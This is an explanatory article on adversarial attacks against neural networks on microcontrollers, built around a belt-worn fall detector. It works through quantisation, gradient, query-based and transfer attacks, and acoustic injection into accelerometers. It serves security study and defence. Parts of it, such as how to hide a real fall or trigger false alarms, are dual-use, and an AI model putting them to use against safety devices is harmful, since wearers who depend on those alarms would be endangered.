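# Adversarial inputs to neural networks on microcontrollers, and the defences against them

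## What happens between the sensor and the label?

A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on a single chip, found in fitness bands, smoke alarms and washing machines. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program labels most of a set of examples correctly. Engineers now run small networks directly on microcontrollers, a practice called TinyML. This lets a device pick out a spoken word, count objects or detect a seizure from its own sensor data without sending that data elsewhere.

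Someone who studies a neural network of any size can often alter an input slightly so that the network gives it the wrong label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. Research on adversarial examples is still new for microcontrollers. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted about 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software from 2015 to 2023, and only 9 on security. Much of the evidence on attacks and defences therefore comes from larger machines and may not apply to microcontrollers.

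We can see where a wrong label can come from by following one prediction through a fall detector worn on a belt. Its three-axis accelerometer measures acceleration in three perpendicular directions 50 times a second, with a range of about ±4 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface). The network sorts two seconds of movement at a time into one of four classes: still, walking, running or falling. The detector sets off an alarm when the label is "falling".

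### From movement to 300 numbers

Inside the accelerometer, a tiny weight called the proof mass hangs on silicon springs. When the wearer moves, the mass shifts from its resting position and unbalances a pair of capacitors. STMicroelectronics' *lis3dsh Datasheet*, which describes one such chip, puts the capacitors at a few picofarads at rest and the largest change in the range of femtofarads, which are a thousand times smaller. An amplifier turns the change in capacitance into a usable voltage.

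The voltage then goes through a low-pass filter, which removes vibrations faster than the movements of interest, and on to a converter, which turns it into a number. EEJournal (2017) gives this order for digital accelerometers in general. The filter is needed because 50 readings a second can represent only movements slower than 25 cycles a second, and anything faster that reaches the converter appears in the readings as slow movement. But attacks with sound exploit the amplifier, which comes before the filter and, as IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* points out, handles the raw signal with the fast vibrations still in it.

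The device's program collects two seconds of readings, 100 on each of three axes, for a total of 300 values. This block is called the window. The fall detector feeds the window directly to the network, while some systems compute summary features first. *UR2M*, by Jia, Kwon and colleagues, does this for audio in an event detector for wearable devices. Either way, nothing after the converter has access to the movement itself, so if the 300 values describe a stumble that never happened, the network has nothing to check them against.

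### What a fixed shape settles, and what it leaves open

The fall detector's network takes exactly 300 input values, a size the engineer fixes when compiling it. The size is fixed because memory is scarce and the engineer has to know before the product ships that everything fits. The three microcontroller boards that Huckelberry and colleagues list have between 340 KB and 1 MB of working memory, 1 to 2 MB of storage, and clocks of 120 to 216 MHz. A Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, has 8 GB of memory and runs at 2.4 GHz. Cheaper chips have even less than the three boards. Jia and colleagues include one at about $2 with 64 KB of working memory and 128 KB of storage. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, an experimental study of attacks on networks of this class, add that these chips typically have a single core and no memory management unit, so they cannot run a Unix-like operating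 system.

The fixed input shape makes memory use and the amount of computation easy to work out. The window takes 300 bytes at one byte per value, or 1,200 bytes as ordinary 32-bit numbers. If the first layer has 16 units, each connected to every input, it performs 300 × 16 = 4,800 multiplications for every window, whatever the wearer is doing. Running time is therefore nearly constant in a plain network. The networks of Jia and colleagues, however, stop early when an internal measure of uncertainty is low, so their running time depends on the input values. A program can also reject inputs of the wrong length with a single comparison. If the programmer includes this check, it blocks the oversized inputs that cause many problems in ordinary software.

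None of this restricts the values. Each of the 300 positions can hold any of 256 integers, so there are 256³⁰⁰ possible windows, or roughly 10⁷²². Hardly any of them resemble a person moving, but they all have the right shape, and the network will label every one.

### Rounding and clipping

Before the network can use a reading, the program converts it to an eight-bit integer. This is quantisation, and a network that keeps its inputs, weights and intermediate values in this form is an int8 network. The rule is

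q = clip(round(x/s) + z, −128, 127)

where x is the reading, s is the scale (how much one integer step is worth), z is the zero-point (the integer that stands for a reading of zero), and "clip" replaces anything beyond either limit with the limit itself. ONNX's *QuantizeLinear*, part of the definition of a widely used file format for networks, has the same rule and sends exact halves to the nearest even integer. To go back the other way, Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for software that runs networks on small devices, gives x ≈ (q − z) × s.

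Let s be 1/32 g and z be 0, which suits a range of about ±4 g.

| Reading | x/s | Stored integer | What the integer stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 g | 32.00 | 32 | 1.00 g |
| 1.01 g | 32.32 | 32 | 1.00 g |
| 1.02 g | 32.64 | 33 | 1.03 g |
| 3.97 g | 127.04 | 127 | 3.97 g |
| 9.00 g | 288.00 | 127 | 3.97 g |
| −9.00 g | −288.00 | −128 | −4.00 g |

A change from 1.00 to 1.01 g disappears in the rounding, but an equal change from 1.01 to 1.02 g becomes 0.031 g, about three times larger. An attacker who knows where the rounding border lies can use a much smaller change. Moving the reading from 1.0156 to 1.0157 g crosses the border, so a change of 0.0001 g becomes about 300 times larger. A reading of exactly 1.00 g is in the middle of its rounding step, so no change smaller than about 0.016 g affects the rounded value. Costa and Pinto found both effects in working networks, with quantisation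 damping some disturbances and amplifying others according to their size.

A hard knock against a door frame could produce an acceleration of 9 g. The sensor may top out near 4 g, or a sensor with a wider range may report 9 g correctly and the conversion may clip it. In both cases the network receives 127, the same value it receives for a legitimate 3.97 g. Code can tell the two accelerations apart only if it checks the reading before the conversion and the sensor can report 9 g.

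A finer scale would shrink the rounding error but also the range. Setting s = 1/64 g halves both the step size and the range, which then ends just short of 2 g. Google also allows only one scale and one zero-point for the whole input, so all three axes must use the same step size and range, even if the readings on one of them barely change.

### From integers to an alarm

Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by its weights, which are eight-bit integers too, adds up the products, and converts the totals back to eight bits for the next layer, so rounding and clipping happen at every layer. Google says that different hardware may depart slightly from the specification and give results that are not bit-for-bit identical. A window very close to the border between two classes could plausibly get one label on the engineer's test board and another on the finished product.

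The last layer produces one number v for each class, and a function with the name softmax turns these into scores:

score of class i = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + exp(v₃) + exp(v₄))

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, apart from rounding. In Google's specification, they have a scale of 1/256 and a zero-point of −128, so a stored value of 102 means (102 + 128)/256, or about 0.90. The highest possible score is 255/256. The program picks the class with the highest score, and if that class is "falling", the alarm goes off.

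Softmax divides a fixed total among the network's classes. Even when the input is 300 random integers, the whole total goes to "still", "walking", "running" and "falling", because there is no class for "none of these". A designer can train a fifth class for strange inputs, but the training examples can't cover every kind of strange input.

### How large an attack is, and how much it does

Comparing attacks requires a measure of how much the attacker changed. Write x for the genuine window, x′ for the altered one, and δ = x′ − x for the list of 300 differences. Two measures, or norms, dominate the literature:

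L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₀²)

L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ₃₀₀|

Suppose an attacker adds 0.05 g to all 300 values. The L∞ norm of the change is 0.05 g, and the L2 norm is 0.05 × √300, or about 0.87 g. If the attacker instead adds the whole 0.87 g to a single value, the L2 norm stays the same but the L∞ norm is 17 times larger. A tight L∞ limit therefore allows a small change to every value in the window but not a large change to one, whereas an L2 limit can allow both.

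The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and the attacker may use any x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The value of ε can't be interpreted without its norm and units. With images, researchers often want the change to be too small for a person to notice, and Vassilev and colleagues describe the budget's purpose in those terms. That reasoning doesn't apply to a fall detector, because nobody is looking at the trace. A sensible ε for a sensor has to be based on a physical quantity, such as the sensor's noise or the strongest vibration an attacker could plausibly cause.

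Two percentages describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network labels correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked test inputs that it still labels correctly. Suppose the fall detector labels 940 of 1,000 test windows correctly, but only 610 after an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.05 g. Its clean accuracy is 94% and its adversarial accuracy is 61%. The 61% applies only to that attack. A better attack with the same budget might reduce it to 20%, so a figure from one attack can overestimate the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack but can't underestimate it. Many defences have done well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, as Vassilev and colleagues describe.

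### What the attacker knows and can touch

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture, the weights, the training data, and any defence. An attack designed around a known defence is an adaptive attack. A score-only attacker can submit inputs and read the class scores, while a label-only attacker sees only the winning label. Papers use different names for these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call both score-only and label-only attacks "black-box" and keep "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. Costa and Pinto use "gray-box" for score-only and "black-box" for label-only. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label; other attackers accept any wrong label.

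Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is fairly realistic for this hardware, because anyone can buy the product and take it apart. Huckelberry and colleagues class extracting a microcontroller's memory, which holds the weights, as an attack that needs physical access but has low complexity.

Attackers without the model's weights have to experiment by querying it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Running 1,000 queries takes moments on a computer, but on the fall detector each query needs a new two-second window, so the same number takes 33 minutes of carefully controlled shaking. After each query, the attacker learns only whether the alarm went off.

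Where an attacker can intervene matters at least as much as what they know. Some attackers can write digital values, for instance by tampering with the wires between the sensor and the microcontroller, and can set each of the 300 numbers separately. Others can act only on the physical scene, by moving the device, shaking it or playing sound at it. The effects of these actions have to pass through the mass, the amplifier, the filter and the converter. These attackers can't change one reading without affecting its neighbours, because the filter spreads a sudden change over time. They also usually don't know when a window begins. Physical attacks on cameras, such as the stickers on road signs that Vassilev and colleagues describe, similarly have to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting.

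Costa and Pinto test only digital attacks, which they note dominate the literature. These tests are useful to a designer as a worst case, because if no change within the budget can alter the label, then no physical change within the same budget can either. They are less useful as a model of real attacks, since a person who can rewrite the window in the device's memory can probably rewrite the label too, and has no need of an adversarial example. A physical attacker also has no reason to stay within the budget. If the budget is 0.05 g, someone who can shake the device at 2 g can exceed it.

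### Three threats

Three different kinds of input can therefore make the fall detector give a wrong label, and a defence against one may do nothing against the others.

Small calculated perturbations are the classic adversarial examples. Every value in the perturbed window is in range, the window lies within ε of a genuine one, and the two look like the same movement when plotted. The network mislabels the perturbed window even though it still contains the information needed for the right label. Real attackers don't always calculate their perturbations. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

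Readings can fall outside the operating envelope without an attacker. The envelope is the range of values, rates of change and conditions for which the engineers designed and tested the sensor and the network. A 9 g knock falls outside it, and so does a week of readings from a device worn on the belt of someone whose gait resembles nothing in the training data. The network has had no chance to learn the right label for such readings, but it outputs a label anyway. Clipping makes this worse because it can turn an impossible reading into one that looks ordinary.

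False readings within the envelope come from signal injection, in which a physical stimulus makes the sensor report something untrue. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues did this to accelerometers with sound in *WALNUT*. Their abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Acoustic Attack Against Accelerometers* (2017), describes a way for attackers to "deliver chosen digital values" to systems that rely on the sensor. The resulting window of 300 numbers might perfectly match a recording of walking even though nobody walked. If the network labels it "walking", it has labelled the numbers correctly, so further training would not correct the result.

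## How can a small change to the input change the label?

An attacker can change the fall detector's label by adding or subtracting 0.1 g at each of its 300 readings, if they pick the right sign for each one. Adding 0.1 g to just one reading will rarely affect the label. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a much simpler detector, with a single layer and a single output.

### Adding up 300 small changes

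The simple detector multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant b:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀ + b

It reports a fall if s is above zero. When the attacker changes the window from x to x + δ, the score changes by w·δ, whatever the wearer was doing. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε where the weight is positive and adds ε where it is negative. Every position then lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, so the largest possible shift is

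ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₀|)

If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 0.1 g, changing one reading by ε can lower the score by 0.001, and changing all 300 readings can lower it by 0.3. A window that scored 0.2 and counted as a fall would then score −0.1 and no longer count as one.

Random noise of the same size changes the score much less. If each reading goes up or down by 0.1 g at random, roughly half the contributions are +0.001 and half are −0.001, so most of them cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √300, or about 0.017. To take 0.2 off the score, the sum would have to fall more than 11 standard deviations below its average, which in practice never happens. An engineer who shakes the detector at random and sees no wrong labels therefore learns very little about how it responds to calculated perturbations.

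When all the weights are the same size, the worst-case shift is √n times the standard deviation of the shift caused by random noise, where n is the number of inputs. This factor is 17 for the fall detector and 166 for the 96 × 96 colour images in one of Costa and Pinto's tests, which have 27,648 values each. With more inputs, an attacker can combine more small changes that push the output in the same direction, even though no single value changes by more than before.

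This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who tested it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is not a tiny change, but people can still read the digits easily.

### Networks with several layers

A real network has nonlinear steps between its layers. A common one, ReLU, keeps a unit's total if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. As long as no unit switches between the two cases, the numbers that go into the softmax are a linear function of the input, and the sum above applies to them exactly. When a unit switches, the weights of that linear function change.

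Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are linear enough for the attack to work because designers choose near-linear parts to make training easier. With ε = 0.1, their method made a network that classifies small colour photographs mislabel 87% of its test images, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 97%.

The strict version of the linear explanation is wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an original image and its adversarial example lie in different linear regions, and that the network's output changes slope more often along the attack direction than along a random one. However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the target class's score before the softmax changes mostly linearly on the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation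 above 0.9 on 1,000 images from each of two datasets.

These findings are compatible, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. The two papers also used different attacks, so they measured different directions. The linear sum seems useful for choosing which way to push each reading, but less reliable for predicting how far the score will move.

### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss J, a number that is large when the network gives the right class a low score. An attacker adjusts the input instead, to increase the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss changes as each of the 300 readings increases. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, calculates all 300 rates in one pass back through the network.

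Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where y is the right label. If the gradient values for three readings are 0.8, −0.02 and 0.3, the attacker adds ε to the first, subtracts it from the second and adds it to the third. Only the signs matter. For the simple linear detector this is exactly the worst-case change. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label puts that label in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

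The method is fast, but it relies on a gradient measured at the original window, and that gradient may no longer be right once some units have switched. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any result outside the budget back into it. Under an L∞ budget, the projection clips each reading to within ε of its original value. Take a reading of 1.00 g with ε = 0.10 g and α = 0.04 g. Three upward steps would bring it to 1.12 g, but the projection reduces this to 1.10 g. If the gradient later changes sign, the reading can come down again.

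Attackers usually run projected gradient descent from several random starting points within the budget, because a single run can get stuck at a peak in the loss, where no small step increases it, even though a better adversarial example exists elsewhere. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which popularised the method, reports experiments in which these peaks had a surprisingly manageable structure. Based on this evidence, but without a proof, it proposes the method as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark for defences.

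Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. Instead of fixing a budget and doing as much damage as possible within it, their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. For the L2 norm, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's number for class i before the softmax. Suppose the fall detector's numbers are 4.0 for "falling", 2.5 for "walking" and less for the other two, and the attacker wants "walking". Then f is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5, and it drops to zero when "walking" draws level. With κ = 0 there is nothing to gain beyond that point. With κ = 2 the attack keeps going until "walking" leads by 2, which gives the wrong label a higher score.

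The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to getting the wrong label, relative to keeping the change small. If c is too low, the attack leaves the window almost unchanged, and if it is too high, the attack changes the window more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that works. When comparing versions of f, they tried 20 values of c for each example and ran 10,000 steps for each value, so one example could take 200,000 gradient calculations, while the fast gradient sign method needs one. An ordinary computer can do this without much trouble for a network small enough for a microcontroller.

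The altered input also has to be one that the device could receive. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any uᵢ, so the attack can adjust uᵢ freely. They then round each pixel to one of 256 levels. The changes were so small that rounding spoiled some of the attacks, but adjusting one pixel at a time always made them work again. In one extreme case, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel fooled a large image network.

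Earlier attacks had succeeded only 0.5% of the time against defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, but Carlini and Wagner's succeeded every time. All three gradient attacks are still used on small hardware. Paul and Zuzak (2026) used them in *AdvScan* to test an adversarial-example detector with three benchmark networks on two STM32 microcontrollers.

### Attacks without the gradient

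A score-only attacker can't calculate a gradient, but can try a change and see whether the scores move the right way. The Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), designed for images, starts by adding vertical stripes, each at +ε or −ε. It then picks a random square, sets the change in each colour channel there to +ε or −ε, and queries the network. It keeps the new square if the right class's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search continues. Almost every pixel stays at the edge of the budget throughout, which is also where the worst case lies for a linear score. On a large image dataset, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best comparable attack of its time. It also isn't affected by gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because its gradients give the attacker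 no useful direction. For a motion sensor, the natural equivalent of a square would be a run of consecutive readings.

An attacker who sees only the winning label gets no sign of progress until that label changes. The Boundary Attack by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoids this problem by starting from an input that already has the wrong label. To disguise a fall as walking, the attacker would start with a recording of walking. In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step that keeps the same distance from the fall, then a small step towards it, and keeps a step only if the label is still "walking". The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs, aiming for about half of the sideways steps to succeed. The result is a window that is very close to the fall but that the network still labels "walking". On three large image networks, the changes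 it found were typically smaller than those from Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, but slightly larger than those from DeepFool, another gradient attack.

These attacks can need many queries. The Square Attack's standard schedule allows 10,000, which would take about five and a half hours on the fall detector at two seconds each. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries in label-only attacks by comparing two directions without locating the exact border for either. It tries both at the same distance, and if only one of them changes the label, that direction is better. An attacker who can hold a probe close to the chip may also be able to use its electromagnetic emissions during the calculation, which can reveal the numbers behind the scores.

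Attackers can also avoid most of the queries by training their own network, called a surrogate, and using its gradients. The linear detector shows why a rough copy may be enough. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the right sign at 75% of the 300 positions. Then 225 of the attacker's changes help and 75 hurt, so the score moves by 0.15. That is half the maximum, but almost nine times the standard deviation of the random noise.

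Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of transfer attack on small hardware in *Enhancing TinyML Security*. They describe how an attacker can query a device, record its outputs and train a surrogate model on them. They ran the fast gradient sign method on a PC and report that the resulting attacks also worked on a Raspberry Pi and an ESP32, a microcontroller with 520 KB of working memory.

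### When the input is a stream

Each of these attacks changes one complete window, and the attacker knows where it begins and ends. But a sensor produces a continuous stream, and activity recognisers usually move a sliding window along it, according to *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020). Designers often overlap successive windows so that the recogniser doesn't miss a movement on the border between two of them.

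Overlapping windows make the attack harder because a change that lowers one window's score may raise another's. Suppose the simple detector starts a new two-second window every second. Each reading then belongs to two windows, and the 70th reading on an axis in one window is the 20th in the next, where it is multiplied by a different weight. A single change can lower both scores only if the two weights have the same sign. With signs distributed at random, the attacker can lower each score by only about 0.15 on average, instead of 0.3. With a new window every half-second, each reading belongs to four windows and the figure falls to about 0.11.

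How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a false alarm needs only one window to be labelled "falling", but one who wants to hide a real fall has to change the label of every window in which the network would have recognised it.

The attack is also much weaker if the attacker doesn't know when a window begins. If a prepared pattern of vibration arrives one reading late, a delay of 0.02 seconds, each change is multiplied by its neighbour's weight. In the linear detector with random signs, this reduces the shift from 0.3 to about the level of noise. Mistiming probably weakens attacks on real networks less. Many of these networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small group of weights at every position in the window, so a pattern that works in one place has a fair chance of working in another.

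To prepare for an unknown delay, the attacker can look for a single pattern that does well on average over many delays:

maximise (1/K) × [ J(x + δ⁽¹⁾, y) + … + J(x + δ⁽ᴷ⁾, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where δ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the pattern shifted by the k-th delay. Ishida and Ono (2020), in *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, applied this idea to spoken commands. Their program evolved a population of 100 candidate sounds for up to 2,000 generations and tested each candidate at nine delays of up to half a second. That comes to as many as 1.8 million queries for one run. At one second per query the run would last three weeks, so an attack like this is practical only on a copy of the network.

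A repeating pattern reduces the number of delays to consider. If a vibration repeats every 10 readings, it can line up with the window in only 10 ways. But the attacker can then choose only 10 values per axis, or 30 in all, instead of 300.

The attacker also can't know exactly how the wearer will move, so needs one perturbation that works for many windows, called a universal perturbation. Against the linear detector, every optimal attack is universal because the best signs depend only on the weights. The same 300 changes take 0.3 off the score of any window. In a network with several layers, the gradient depends on the window, so the attacker collects recordings and maximises the average loss over all the recordings and delays. One pattern can never do better on average than a separate pattern made for each window and delay, so results for single, perfectly aligned windows overstate what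 a perturbation of the same size can achieve against a live stream.

### Spoken commands

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, described an early audio attack on a lightweight keyword spotter, the kind of network that TinyML devices run. The spotter labelled about 90% of one-second clips correctly. The program computes summary features from the sound before passing them to the network. The researchers considered that step an obstacle to calculating gradients, so they used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the class scores. It adds random noise to many copies of a clip, favours the copies with the highest score for the wanted word, mixes them in pairs, adds a little more noise and repeats.

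The attackers took 50 clips of each of ten words and tried to turn every clip into each of the other nine words, 4,500 attempts in all. Of these, 87% succeeded within 500 rounds, with a median time of 37 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. They report a 100% success rate when any wrong word counted as a success. The noise affected only the lowest 8 bits of some of the 16-bit samples, so no sample changed by more than about 0.4% of the full range. Twenty-three listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They heard the original word 89% of the time and the attackers' word 0.6% of the time.

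A second group got similar results with the same method. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) reports that 1,672 of 1,800 newly generated examples (93%) received a wrong label. That figure counts any wrong word, so it doesn't mean that the attack improved on the earlier 87%.

Alzantot and colleagues gave the altered files directly to the network rather than playing them through a loudspeaker to a microphone, which they expected to be harder. Their success rate therefore applies to an attacker who can replace the digital audio. Someone in the room with a loudspeaker would also have to deal with echoes, background noise and not knowing when the window starts.

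### Body-worn motion sensors

Sah and Ghasemzadeh studied activity recognisers, which are closer to the fall detector. They tested whether adversarial examples made for one recogniser also fool another that the attacker can only query. Their attacks included the fast gradient sign method, a version of it that takes repeated small steps, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They tested transfer between different kinds of model, between people, between sensor positions on the body and between datasets.

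The attacks transferred well in most cases when any wrong label counted as a success, but success ranged from 0% to 80% when the attacker wanted a particular label. Transfer dropped sharply as the two systems' training data became less alike. An attacker who trains a surrogate on a public collection of wrist recordings may therefore have little success against a detector worn on a belt, and would do better to buy the same product and record data with it.

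Overlapping windows make it harder to hide a fall from a detector than to cause a false alarm, because the attacker has to succeed in every window that would have set off the alarm, whereas a false alarm takes only one. These results make hiding a fall easier by comparison, because the attacker can accept "still", "walking" or "running". A false alarm requires the label "falling", and transfer attacks are much less dependable when they aim for a particular label. Sah and Ghasemzadeh changed recorded data rather than shaking or moving a sensor, so their success rates don't account for how the mass, the filter and the converter would alter the same perturbation.

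## Does eight-bit arithmetic protect the network?

Researchers developed most of the attacks above on float networks, which calculate with 32-bit floating-point numbers. A microcontroller usually runs an int8 network instead, and rounding can erase a small perturbation, as when 1.01 g becomes 1.00 g. This defeats some attacks, but most of the protection disappears if the attacker calculates the perturbation on a float version of the network, and some disappears even if the attacker has only a rough copy.

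### The same networks at three precisions

Costa and Pinto compared float, 16-bit and int8 versions of small networks for three image tasks. One network sorts 32 × 32 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten classes. Another detects whether there is a person in a 96 × 96 image, and the third sorts pictures of coffee plants into four classes of disease. Converting the networks after training barely reduced their accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the float version scored 88.3%, the 16-bit version 88.2% and the int8 version 87.5%. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell by 0.3 points or less.

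They then ran ten attacks. Six need an exact gradient, which an int8 network doesn't have because its output changes in steps. The gradient is zero between steps and undefined at each one. For these six, the researchers attacked the float network, rounded the altered images and passed them to the quantised versions. This is a transfer attack with an unusually good surrogate, because the target is a rounded version of the float network. The other four need only queries, so the researchers ran them both directly on each quantised network and by transfer from the float one.

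The table gives the adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 for seven of the ten attacks, including two versions of Carlini and Wagner's.

| Attack | What it needs | Float network | Int8, attacked directly | Int8, transferred from float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack (L∞) | Scores | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
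| GeoDA | Labels | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool | Gradient | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner (L2) | Gradient | 0.0% | – | 75.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner (L∞) | Gradient | 0.0% | – | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | Gradient | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

ZOO estimates the gradient from queries. GeoDA treats the border between two classes as locally flat and searches for the shortest path across it. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including the Square Attack and two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size.

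The Square Attack had an L∞ budget of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. Running it directly on the int8 network lowered accuracy by only 5.2 points, to 82.3%. When the researchers ran it on the float network and transferred the results, the int8 network's accuracy fell to 29.9%. For most of the images, therefore, harmful perturbations existed within the same budget but the direct attack failed to find them. The direct test alone would overstate how much protection quantisation gives.

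AutoAttack did even more damage with a budget of 0.004, which is about one brightness level. After the transfer, the int8 network labelled only 9.8% of the images correctly, roughly what it would get by guessing. The person detector got 2.2% right. The coffee network got 9.5% right, although the attack on it had a larger budget of 0.009.

### Why the direct attacks failed

The int8 network's apparent robustness against ZOO and the Square Attack is a case of gradient masking. ZOO moves one input value up and down by a small amount h and estimates the slope from the two outputs:

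slope ≈ ( f(x + h) − f(x − h) ) / 2h

Suppose the fall detector reads 1.00 g and h is 0.001 g. Both 1.001 g and 0.999 g become the integer 32, so the network receives the same window twice. The estimated slope is zero, and the attacker can't tell from it which way to push the reading. If h is 0.02 g, the integers are 33 and 31, a jump of two rounding steps. Costa and Pinto argue that such jumps can make the estimated slope far too large, which is no more useful to the attacker than a slope of zero.

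In an extreme example, ZOO changed an average of zero values per image when attacking the CIFAR-10 int8 network, and accuracy stayed at 87.5%.

The researchers also used this method to estimate the gradients of the three CIFAR-10 networks and counted the zeros. Zeros made up 70.2% of the values for the float network, 72.7% for the 16-bit one and 88.2% for the int8 one. Most values were therefore zero even without quantisation, but the share that gave the attacker a direction fell from 29.8% in the float network to 11.8% in the int8 one, a factor of about 2.5.

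Rounding the output scores may also hinder the attacker. Suppose the fall detector's number for "falling" leads "walking" by 8 before the softmax, with the other two classes far behind. The scores are then 0.9997 and 0.0003, which the int8 network stores as 255/256 and 0. If the attacker cuts the lead to 7, the scores become 0.9991 and 0.0009, but the network stores the same two values. The Square Attack keeps a change only when the stored scores show a smaller lead, so it would discard this one. The lead has to fall to about 6.2 before the stored score for "walking" changes. This would help to explain why a direct Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the 16-bit network, whose scores have much finer steps, to 16.4%.

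Label-only attacks don't have this problem because they don't use the scores. The Boundary Attack, run directly on each network, left the int8 network with 6.5% accuracy, slightly less than the float network's 7.7%.

### Is the border further away?

The Boundary Attack, however, needed larger changes to fool the int8 network than the float one. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 norm of these changes was 1.38 for the int8 network and 0.19 for the float one. Costa and Pinto conclude that quantisation increases the average distance from an image to the nearest border between classes, and that this makes int8 networks generally more robust. They cite an earlier geometric model that predicts the same effect.

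The paper's own transfer results make this hard to accept for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack's examples had an average L2 norm of 0.17, and the int8 network mislabelled about nine in ten of them. So for most images the border was much closer than the Boundary Attack's figure of 1.38 implies. An attack can only set an upper limit on the distance to the border. If it finds a distant adversarial example, the border may be distant or the attack may have missed a closer one, and the second explanation fits better here.

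The other evidence for a more distant border comes from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an input that takes it across the border. On the same DeepFool examples, accuracy was 6.6% for the float network, 46.1% for the 16-bit one and 78.4% for the int8 one. But an example that is barely across the float network's border will often stop working if the border shifts at all, in any direction, so this result would be likely even if the average distance to the border stayed the same.

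### Which perturbations survive the rounding

The size of the change to each pixel explains much of the difference between DeepFool and AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool changed almost every value in the image, by an average of about 0.001. One brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004, so a typical change was about a quarter of a level. If the network's input has one integer step per brightness level, rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. AutoAttack's average change was about 0.003, which is more than half a level, so rounding increases it to a full level and makes the attack slightly stronger.

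The same threshold probably explains Costa and Pinto's results with projected gradient descent. As they increased the attack's budget, the float network's accuracy fell smoothly, while the int8 network's accuracy stayed level for a while and then dropped. The threshold gives a designer little protection, because the attacker chooses the size of the perturbation.

Rounding can't be the only cause of the resistance, because a 16-bit network also resisted many of DeepFool's examples, and its rounding steps are far too fine to remove DeepFool's changes. The examples may also fail because they lie so close to the border. Attackers can easily overcome this by pushing each example further past the border, for instance by raising κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

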